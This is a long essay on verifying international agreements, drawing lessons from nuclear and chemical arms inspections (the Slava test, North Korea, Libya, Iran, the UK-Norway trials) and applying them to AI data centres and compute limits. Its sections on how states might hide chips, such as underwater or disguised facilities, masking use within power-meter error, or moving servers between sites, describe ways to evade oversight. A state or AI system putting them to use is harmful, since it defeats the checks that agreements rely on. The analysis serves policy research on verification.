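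On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Union let five American physicists aboard the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta, to measure the radiation from a live nuclear warhead. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, recalls asking for an assurance that the warhead would be real before he bought $70,000 worth of detectors. Gorbachev reportedly ordered the military to provide one over the strenuous objections of a leading Soviet weapon designer. Cochran learned only the evening before that his team would have ten minutes, and a KGB officer was present to enforce the limit. The Americans stretched this to about 24 minutes by adding set-up and calibration periods.

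The method identifies radioactive materials by the characteristic energies of the gamma rays they emit. The detector recorded 393 counts a second directly above the warhead, 36 on the empty launch tube next to it and 11 further along the deck. More importantly, the energies matched uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons, according to Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*. The host could hardly have faked that result without putting both materials in the tube, so the Americans didn't have to trust the host on this point.

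But they had to take its word that the ship carried no other nuclear weapons. A ban would require inspectors to confirm that warheads were absent, which is much harder. Fetter and colleagues calculated that their detector could identify the materials from only about four metres away, and the *Slava* was 186 metres long. Soviet scientists in a helicopter detected neutrons from the warhead at over 70 metres, so a search of the whole ship was feasible if the warheads were unshielded. A layer of tungsten inside the launch tube could have hidden the gamma rays, although inspectors might have noticed the shielding.

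The immediate political effect was small. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected a proposal to store such weapons on shore, arguing in part that there was still no effective way to verify it. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships anyway, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge the following week. Both sides carried out their pledges without a treaty or joint verification. Cochran argues that public demonstrations influence policymakers far more than papers do. That may be true, but the Soviet Union was collapsing by late 1991, which gave Washington much stronger reasons to act.

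### An empty tunnel in North Korea

The United States chose which site to visit in North Korea, whereas the Soviet hosts had decided what to show their visitors. In August 1998 the press reported that American intelligence agencies suspected there was a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea had frozen its known plutonium production under the 1994 Agreed Framework, a political commitment, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The framework gave the United States no right to enter Kumchang-ri. North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit, then agreed in March 1999 to allow more than one visit. The United States denied paying for access, but it announced food aid and a potato-growing project at about the same time.

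A team of more than a dozen Americans spent several days at the site in May 1999 and measured the tunnels. They found a large, unfinished and empty complex, with no reactor or plutonium extraction plant. The State Department said the tunnels' size and layout made them unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor. The complex was still empty at a second visit a year later.

Nine months had passed between the press reports and the first visit, so the North Koreans could have removed equipment. They could not easily have changed the dimensions of a tunnel, so the measurements were more convincing evidence than the absence of equipment. The visit settled the question about this site but revealed little about the rest of the country. By 2002 American officials believed that North Korea was pursuing another route to a bomb by enriching uranium, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scholars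 a hall full of centrifuges for enriching uranium at its main nuclear centre.

### Libya gives up its weapons

On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. American and British experts had already visited its laboratories and factories. In early 2004 they shipped centrifuge equipment, missile parts and drawings for a nuclear weapon to the United States.

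Existing treaties covered part of this work. Libya had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, so it was already required to report its nuclear material accurately to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004, and the convention's inspectors then oversaw the destruction of more than 3,000 empty bombs. But no treaty required Libya to hand over its missiles or let American and British teams fly its equipment out.

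Libya wanted an end to its isolation and to American sanctions. It also knew it had been caught, because in October 2003 authorities had diverted a Tripoli-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. The interception made the inspectors' work easier, because they could compare Libya's account with what they knew about its suppliers. Analysts still disagree about how much the interception, the sanctions and the invasion of Iraq each influenced Libya's decision.

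Even Libya's apparently wholehearted disarmament was incomplete. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that his regime had kept back. Inspectors had verified the destruction of what Libya showed them, but they had no comparable outside evidence about the shells.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers was much more elaborate, but it was also a political commitment. The State Department told Congress that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons typically use, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal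 and lifted its own sanctions through a binding resolution, but this did not turn Iran's promises into treaty obligations.

The IAEA did the checking, and its powers came from several sources:

| What inspectors could do | Basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Check declared nuclear material at declared sites | Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is legally binding | Continued until Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes |
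| Ask for short-notice access to other places, including undeclared ones | The Additional Protocol, which Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified and agreed to apply under the deal | Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 |
| Monitor uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts | The 2015 deal alone | Iran ended this access in February 2021 |

From January 2016 the agency repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits, apart from two small overruns in its stock of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Access to military sites was more difficult. At Parchin in September 2015, Iranian technicians took the samples themselves under a separate arrangement with the agency. The agency said it had monitored the process, but critics doubted that this was as good as having inspectors take the samples.

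The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them openly, which the inspectors reported. In 2021 Iran withdrew the access it had granted under the deal, and the agency soon lost track of how many centrifuges the country was making. The treaty-based inspections lasted four years longer, but they would have been a poor substitute for the lost access, because a secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges from the workshops that inspectors could no longer see.

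### What the hosts had in common

Each of these hosts had something to gain from being believed. The Soviet Union wanted arms agreements that Washington said were impossible to verify, Libya and Iran wanted sanctions lifted, and North Korea wanted aid. Here too, access tended to last only as long as the reward did. Iran, for example, cut back inspectors' access after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018.

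The visits also worked best when the question was narrow and concerned something physical. Inspectors could measure whether a tunnel would hold a reactor or whether a launch tube contained plutonium. Libya's promise to give up every chemical weapon was much broader, and inspectors missed something when checking it. Broad promises about AI raise the same problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks at past cooperation and how to turn general aims into concrete, checkable claims.

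These cases may make inspection by consent look more effective than it is, because states with something to hide seldom invite anyone. If only honest hosts issue invitations, the visits will nearly always go well, even if the inspectors are incompetent. The record is therefore weak evidence of how often such visits would detect cheating. The same caution applies to AI companies that invite outside evaluators.

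A host is less able to control what inspectors see when the inspectors choose the place. The Americans picked Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, because they suspected it was a nuclear site, and under the Stockholm Document the inspecting state named the area. But for the test on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, the host chose the ship, the missile and the detector's position.

A state that is violating an agreement sometimes invites visitors to see the site in question. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let American congressmen tour a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. The United States had said that the radar violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Satellites had already photographed it, so the Soviet government had little left to conceal and could still hope to win the argument about its purpose. Some of the visitors left doubting that the radar was meant for missile defence.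 Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it broke the treaty.

### What a refusal tells the inspector

If invitations come mostly from honest hosts, a refusal ought to be a sign of guilt. How strong a sign depends on how often honest hosts refuse too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

odds of cheating after a refusal = odds before × (share of cheats who refuse ÷ share of honest hosts who refuse).

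Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a host is cheating. If 90% of cheating hosts would refuse a visit but so would 60% of honest ones, a refusal raises the probability only to about 27%. Honest hosts have many reasons to refuse, such as military secrets or national pride. Suppose instead that the host has promised access in advance, so that only 10% of honest hosts would refuse, while 90% of cheating hosts still would. A refusal then raises the probability to about 69%. A political commitment can have this effect, just as a treaty can, provided that honest governments take it seriously.

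The formula also applies when a host accepts an inspection. In the first example, 10% of cheats and 40% of honest hosts would let the inspector in, so acceptance alone lowers the probability of cheating from 20% to about 6%, before the inspection begins. But if cheats expect the inspection to miss what they are hiding, they will accept as readily as honest hosts, and acceptance will no longer lower that probability.

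A government can also keep its refusals from revealing anything by refusing everyone. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any of its ships carried nuclear weapons, partly because the subject was sensitive in foreign ports. Its silence about a particular ship therefore did not reveal whether that ship was carrying them.

Refusals have been most useful alongside other evidence. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. The agency's samples had already indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and the refusal made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

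Inferring guilt from obstruction can be badly wrong, as it was with Iraq. The Iraqi government obstructed United Nations inspectors through much of the 1990s and kept them out for almost four years after they left in December 1998, although Security Council resolutions obliged it to admit them. Many governments concluded that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and judged that Iraq had destroyed them in 1991. Saddam Hussein had apparently wanted Iran to keep fearing weapons he no longer had, a motive that outsiders had largely overlooked.

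## What a site visit can establish

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and found the declared material where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in buildings that Iraq had not told the agency about. The visits were evidence that Iraq's declaration was correct, but they did not show that it was complete.

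The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes how discoveries of this kind changed the agency's methods. Its inspectors had concentrated on declared material at declared sites until 1993, when the agency began a programme to check also that countries' declarations were complete. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, the agreement on wider access that Iran later applied for some years. The agency now sometimes concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, but this conclusion rests partly on finding "no indications" of undeclared material or activities, which is weaker than knowing that there are none.

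### The steps of an inspection

Nuclear inspectors follow a fairly fixed routine, and much of it would carry over to AI. Suppose an operator has agreed to let inspectors check a data centre with 10,000 AI chips.

The operator first makes a declaration. For a nuclear plant, this covers the layout of the building, the amount and location of the nuclear material, and how the plant accounts for that material. The agency wants this information before any nuclear material arrives. A data-centre operator might declare its floor plans, power supply, network and the serial number of every chip. A declaration commits the operator to claims that inspectors can test, though it is not proof by itself.

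On a baseline visit, inspectors compare the building with the drawings. The IAEA does some of this during construction, when hidden rooms and extra pipes are easier to spot. Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centres, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. Nuclear inspectors also keep a list of the equipment the plant cannot run without, so that later teams can check the plant against it.

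Inspectors may then count every item but measure only a random sample, because measuring takes longer. In the IAEA's terms, an item has a "gross defect" when all or most of its declared material is missing, and a "partial defect" when some fraction is still there. A server case with no chips would be a gross defect, which an inspector could find by opening the case. A server with six of its eight chips would be a partial defect, and would pass a quick count of the cases.

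Inspectors can compare their results with delivery notes, electricity bills and repair logs. A nuclear operator who has diverted material can leave the books unchanged, and then only a measurement will reveal that they are false. Alternatively, the operator can record the loss and pass it off as measurement error. This is easier in a large plant, where genuine measurement errors are larger. Similarly, if power readings are accurate to within 5%, the operator of a 100,000-chip data centre could hide the work of about 5,000 chips within that margin.

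Most discrepancies probably have innocent explanations, such as a typing error, so inspectors first ask the operator for one. If the answer is unsatisfactory, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly disruptive responses, from a focused investigation to a temporary pause in the use of the chips. Inspectors also need to be able to return at short notice. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection, and an operator could truck servers between data centres in the same way. Declared serial numbers would make borrowed servers easier to spot.

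### The odds of finding a breach

Inspectors can rarely go everywhere, so they need to know how much a limited number of visits is worth. Suppose a party has declared *N* sites, *D* of them are in breach, and inspectors visit *n* sites chosen at random. The chance that they visit at least one site in breach is

*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* sites out of *N*. The top of the fraction counts the choices that miss every breach.

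With 100 declared sites, 5 in breach and 10 visited, the fraction simplifies to

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.584,

so *p* is 41.6%. (The taxi inspector who tested ten meters had the same odds.) This assumes that inspectors always recognise a breach when they visit the site. If they recognise it only half the time, *p* falls to 22.8%. That is slightly more than half of 41.6%, because the ten visits may include two or more of the bad sites and so give the inspectors more than one chance. If the breach is at an undeclared site, *p* is zero, even if inspectors visit all 100 declared ones.

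The IAEA works in the other direction. It chooses the probability of detection it wants and calculates how many items to check, using the approximation

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*)),

where β is the chance of missing the breach that the agency is willing to accept. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The agency treats 75 kg of uranium-235 in this form as potentially enough for a bomb, so a state would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. Inspectors need to measure only five assemblies, picked at random, for a 50% chance of finding one of the dummies. The usual target is 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

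For the 100 sites with 5 in breach, a 90% target requires 37 visits. If the party put its whole breach at one site, the same target would require 90 visits. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because a bomb needs a certain amount of material, which sets a minimum for *D*. AI has no comparable agreed quantity, and a single large data centre may be enough to break a rule.

### When the odds deter

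A 41.6% chance of detection may sound poor, but it could be enough to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a party gains *b* from an undetected breach and loses *c* if inspectors catch it. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*, which is negative when

*p* > *b* / (*b* + *c*).

If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 25%. Ten visits would therefore deter the party if inspectors always recognise a breach, which gives a 41.6% chance of detection, but not if they recognise it only half the time, which lowers the chance to 22.8%. Better training could matter as much as more visits. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition from a game-theoretic model of an arms-control agreement in which each side chooses its best response to the other.

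The calculation has to use the *p* for the method of cheating that inspectors are least likely to detect, because a party that wants to cheat will look for that method. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly that of the weakest part of the system. If inspectors have a 41.6% chance of finding a breach at a declared site but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden one, the party will build a hidden site and the effective *p* is 10%. Extra visits to declared sites would then add no deterrence.

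The model also leaves out a good deal:

- **Punishment may not follow detection.** It can also come slowly, as with Megaspeed. If a party expects to pay the penalty only half the time it is caught, the threshold in the example rises from 25% to 40%, and ten perfect visits barely exceed it.
- **Honest parties can set off false alarms.** If a share α of them do and each alarm costs the party *f*, complying becomes less attractive and the threshold rises to (*b* + α*f*) / (*b* + *c*). With a false-alarm rate of 20% and a cost equal to *b*, it goes from 25% to 30%.
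- **Visits may be predictable.** Avenhaus discusses ticket inspections in Munich, where fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. One likely reason was that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them.
- **A late detection may be useless.** The IAEA estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, so a yearly visit to a store of it would come far too late.

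Inspectors have interests of their own too. The standard theory of deterrence treats the chance of detection as fixed. Spengler, of the University of York, recounts an objection by the political scientist George Tsebelis: if a heavier penalty frightens people into compliance, inspectors have less reason to inspect, and people may end up cheating about as often as before. One remedy is to commit the inspector in advance. In a game-theoretic model of inspection with false alarms, Avenhaus finds that the inspector can induce compliance by credibly announcing beforehand how strict its tests will be. The law requiring the PCAOB to inspect large accounting firms every year is a similar commitment.

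Nobody knows *b* and *c* precisely for a real government, and the IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The formula is still useful for comparisons. For example, it shows that no realistic number of visits will deter a party with very little to lose.

### Inside an AI data centre

Chips are the easiest thing to check on a site visit, because inspectors can compare serial numbers with sales records, much as American officers do in an end-use check. If a chip is gone, that suggests the operator has moved or sold it, and a chip missing from the records suggests an undeclared supply.

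Electricity use gives inspectors a second estimate of the number of chips. AI hardware is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly a kilowatt each. If an operator declares 10,000 such chips and the building draws a steady 15 MW, inspectors should ask what is using the other 5 MW. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so inspectors would also need to know which models are installed.

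Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so inspectors can use the cooling system to check the meter reading. Cooling capacity also indicates how far the site could grow. If a site has 30 MW of cooling but its chips draw only 10 MW, more chips may be on order, or there may be a second hall that is not on the drawings.

The network connecting the chips gives some idea of what they are for. Training a large model means splitting one calculation among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, which requires dense and very fast connections. Smaller groups of chips with slower links can answer users' questions. An inspector who follows the cables can see whether a hall could work as one large training machine, and perhaps whether a cable leads somewhere undeclared. But the wiring shows only what the operator could do, since a cluster built for training can also serve users.

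Software can help identify AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such classifiers have done so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But when training is rare, most of the jobs a classifier flags may not be training. Suppose a shared data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 19 of the training jobs and 49 of the others, so only 28% of the flagged jobs will be training. The 95% figure also comes from data centres whose operators were cooperating, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on operators who disguise their work.

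None of these methods reveal what a computation is for. A run that trains a model to design vaccines may use the same chips and as much power as one that trains a model to design pathogens. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to examine the data, the code or the finished model, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. They would also need some assurance that the model they examined was the one the company was running.

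Inspectors can also miss small clusters. Baker and colleagues limit most of their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly because smaller ones could fall within the margin of error. But some rules would have to cover smaller activities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limits on research itself, and finds AI research harder to detect than the activities that past agreements covered. The only research inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and research needs relatively few chips. A developer can also spread one training run over many small sites, so that none of them looks important.

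### Searching for undeclared data centres

A search for hidden sites can begin with satellite images, which do not require the other side's consent. Aircraft can capture more detail but need access to the airspace. Electricity records would also help, but the local utility has to provide them, and a government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to tell it to do so.

Satellite images reveal large data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has to get rid of 10 MW of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers or large chillers. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building are unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the sort of chiller found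 on a supermarket or hospital, and one with 100 fits entirely into a 12-metre shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They rely heavily on one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that even when satellites detect a data centre, they are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, though infrared images may help to show which buildings are in use.

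A government could try to hide a data centre underground, inside an ordinary-looking factory, or even under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but a finished site would be much harder to find. A site disguised as a factory seems more practical, because lorries and staff can come and go without attracting attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

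How much this matters depends on the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting training to 10²⁴ operations. A site with 10,000 chips would reach that limit in about three days if each chip sustained about 400 trillion operations a second, which is realistic for an H100. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which the same site would need almost eight years to reach. A search that misses sites of this size is therefore nearly useless for enforcing the first limit but may be good enough for the second. The stricter limits will also become more attractive over time, as better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computing.

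#### Following the chips

Another approach is to use sales records to trace who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000, so this sets only a loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which is based on public sources, covers only 15% of the chips.

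New chips are easier to track because very few firms can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories depend on. If governments recorded every new chip as it left the factory and tracked it to a known data centre, they would only have to search for the chips already sold. This would need cooperation from a few companies and their governments, but not necessarily from the country where the chips end up. It would work less well against a country that learned to make its own chips.

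#### People who know

Authorities can also learn about data centres from the people who build and run them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests interviewing cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as AI researchers, since any of them might mention an undeclared site. It also proposes that the authorities pose as buyers or sellers of chips to infiltrate smuggling networks.

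Whistleblowers may be even more useful, because they can report what a computation is for as well as where it takes place. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of reporting a breach, a project with 100 insiders would have a 63% chance of exposure and one with 10 insiders about 10%. Baker and colleagues counted far more people on large AI projects, with 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a government planning a secret project would pick a small, loyal team and watch it closely, so the real chance of exposure could be much lower. Teams may also be shrinking, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

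A whistleblower programme works best if the host cooperates. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a government cannot quietly prevent reports. Without the host's agreement, a foreign government can still offer a secure channel and perhaps a reward or asylum, but employees who use it may risk an espionage charge.

Combining these methods raises the chance of finding a hidden site. If satellites, sales records and whistleblowers each had an independent 10% chance of revealing it, the combined chance would be 27%, just above the 25% threshold in the earlier example. In practice the chances are not fully independent, because a careful government will try to defeat all the methods at once. But avoiding one method can increase exposure to another. A government that moves a data centre under the sea to escape satellites may have to hire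 one of the few companies with experience of building there, as Baker and colleagues point out, and that company's staff would then know about the site.

### What the feasibility studies rate as ready

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree that the simpler of these methods are available to governments now, but that the most informative ones need years of work.

| Method | What is ready | What is not |
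|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now (Ansari) | They leave out chips that a company runs for itself |
| Satellite images | Feasible within a year (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | Small or disguised sites |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection (Ansari) | No published study gives its false-alarm rate for AI training |
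| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement (Baker and colleagues) | Nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state |
| Sensors and network monitors attached to chips | Some versions could be fitted to existing chips (Baker and colleagues) | The analysis is unsolved, and precise checks might take millions of devices |
| Meters built into chips | Some chips already have counters, though not tamper-proof ones (Ansari) | Secure versions need 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years to spread |

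Some of the disagreements come from different ideas of what "ready" means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of satellite monitoring as high, based on whether governments could start soon. They plainly could, since they already have the satellites. Baker and colleagues ask whether a method would withstand a state determined to defeat it, and they class satellite images and inspections for undeclared clusters as only supplementary. Similarly, Ansari rates the software that recognises AI training as deployable where operators cooperate, while Baker and colleagues consider its results too coarse to settle any of the main questions alone. Baker and colleagues' test is the better one to apply to a rival state's data centres.

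The sources disagree more substantially about the chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could control these chips with existing methods, and think hidden sites are the part of the problem most likely to defeat governments. They argue that the authorities can cut the power if monitoring leaves any doubt. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around technical monitoring of known chips until much more research has been done.

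Koopmanschap and Barten may be right about a system in which inspectors have permanent access to every large data centre and the authority to shut it down, but they deliberately set aside the legal and political obstacles to creating one. An inspector admitted by contract or invitation can't switch off a rival government's computers, and has to rely on the monitoring that Baker and colleagues consider unfinished. Such a visit can establish that the declared chips are present and draw a plausible amount of power, but not yet that a determined operator is using them as declared.

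## How inspection is squared with secrecy

The evidence that would show what a data centre is computing is also the evidence its operator most wants to keep from a rival. Arms-control negotiators have struggled with the same problem for a century. An inspector who sees enough of a missile factory to count the missiles may also learn how to build them or where to aim an attack.

### Enough access for one side, too much for the other

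Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control. They begin with a puzzle. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that leaves them equally matched at lower cost. Fear of secret cheating seems to explain why they rarely make one, but a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look. Coe and Vaynman explain why states don't:

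1. A state will keep a deal only if its rival has a good enough chance of catching it cheating. The deal therefore needs a minimum level of access.
2. Access also reveals things the deal does not cover, such as the weak points of a base.
3. The inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns. If it learns enough, attacking or building more weapons may pay better than keeping the deal. There is therefore a maximum level of access that the host can safely allow.
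4. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum, and often it is higher.

Their formal model gives the minimum. Leaving out the discount for later gains, a state will keep the deal if

[*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)] × *S* ≥ *qG* − *k*,

where *q* is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period and *t* is the chance that monitoring detects one that has not yet succeeded. The programme costs *k*, and success is worth *G* more than getting caught. *S* is the most that the other side can offer for compliance. The left side is the reward that a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

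Suppose *S* is 3, *G* is 20 and *k* is 0.5. If the programme has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring must detect it at least 44% of the time. If the chance of success is 15%, the minimum rises to 80%. Suppose also that the host cannot safely allow access that gives more than a 60% chance of detection. A deal is then possible for the slower programme, with a detection chance anywhere between 44% and 60%, but not for the faster one.

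Secrecy doesn't prevent verification when outsiders can see enough without the host's help. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship under construction was hard to hide from spies and newspapers. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how few forces it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of this weakness, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

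Coe and Vaynman also dispute the common view that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors to keep Iran afraid. They rely on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for that view and plenty against it. They argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors because he feared for his life. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. Nearly all the obstruction happened at such sites. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. If this is right, Iraq had almost as much reason to refuse access if it had no weapons as if it had a large stockpile, so its refusals were weak evidence of either.

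The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off may not have been what prevented a deal at every point in those races. But the documents show officials worrying about it in three very different periods, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Civilian look-alikes

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two features. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military version from its civilian counterpart. If the two look alike, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If it is widely used, a close look reveals more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

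| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: several agreements | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

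Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons are one example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1978 Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused, but they struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to check that it wasn't one. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections would disclose too much about American military and civilian satellites. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of inspection.

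Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems look alike and both will be everywhere. They suggest rules on how states use AI instead of what they possess, and accept that inspectors would then find a violation only after the damage was done. Their forecast seems right for the software in a drone, but less convincing for training large models, which takes thousands of chips in a building with its own power supply. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places such clusters of chips somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are easy to see but the same machines may serve a laboratory, a shopping site and an intelligence agency.

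### Managed access to a mock bomb

One way to protect secrets during an inspection is managed access, in which the host lets outsiders into a sensitive place under agreed rules about where they go and what they see. Telecoms vendors similarly let reviewers read source code only in a secure room. The most thorough public trial of managed access took place in Norway in June 2009, after Norway and Britain had spent two years working out how a country without nuclear weapons could check that another country was dismantling its own. Even a friendly host has to keep secrets during such an inspection, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other states build a bomb.

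*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two countries, describes a mock inspection in which they swapped roles. Norwegians played the hosts, a nuclear state called Torland that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs. Britons played inspectors from Luvania, who followed one of the bombs through a mock weapons laboratory. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium core. To control the visit, the hosts had the inspectors send in short CVs, hand over their phones and watches, and go through a metal detector. Escorts accompanied the inspectors, covers hid sensitive objects, and markings showed where they could not go. The inspectors wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts read afterwards. The hosts also supplied all the instruments for the high-security area and took the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched.

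The inspectors had to make sure that nobody swapped or removed the core along the way. They swept the rooms for hidden radioactive material and then sealed them. They put glue mixed with glitter on each seal. The glitter sets in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so they compared photographs of the pattern to see whether anyone had replaced the seal. After each stage of the dismantling, they tested the container that was supposed to hold the core and checked that all the others held nothing radioactive.

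Both teams were pleased with the result. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had given away no secrets. But the exercise also exposed several weaknesses:

- Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal.
- Covered tools that the dismantling team needed could not be sealed, so they could have hidden shielded material.
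- The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts' staff, which gave some of them the chance to take measurements unsupervised.
- Nobody checked whether the hosts had tampered with the instruments they supplied.

The most serious weakness was that the inspectors could not confirm that the object they started with was a Torland bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem". If the hosts had presented a convincing dummy, the inspectors would have followed it from start to finish while the real bomb stayed in a bunker.

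Britain hosted a further exercise at its Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, and it went worse. The British team had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no plans of the building and misunderstood what it was for. They could not work out how someone might smuggle material out. The hosts would not discuss how the container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals or detectors would work on it. The comparison with 2009 is not exact, because the 2010 visit was only preliminary. Still, the 2009 inspectors had called their hosts' cooperation "exemplary", and the difference in the hosts' attitude probably mattered more than any difference in equipment.

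### A light instead of a measurement

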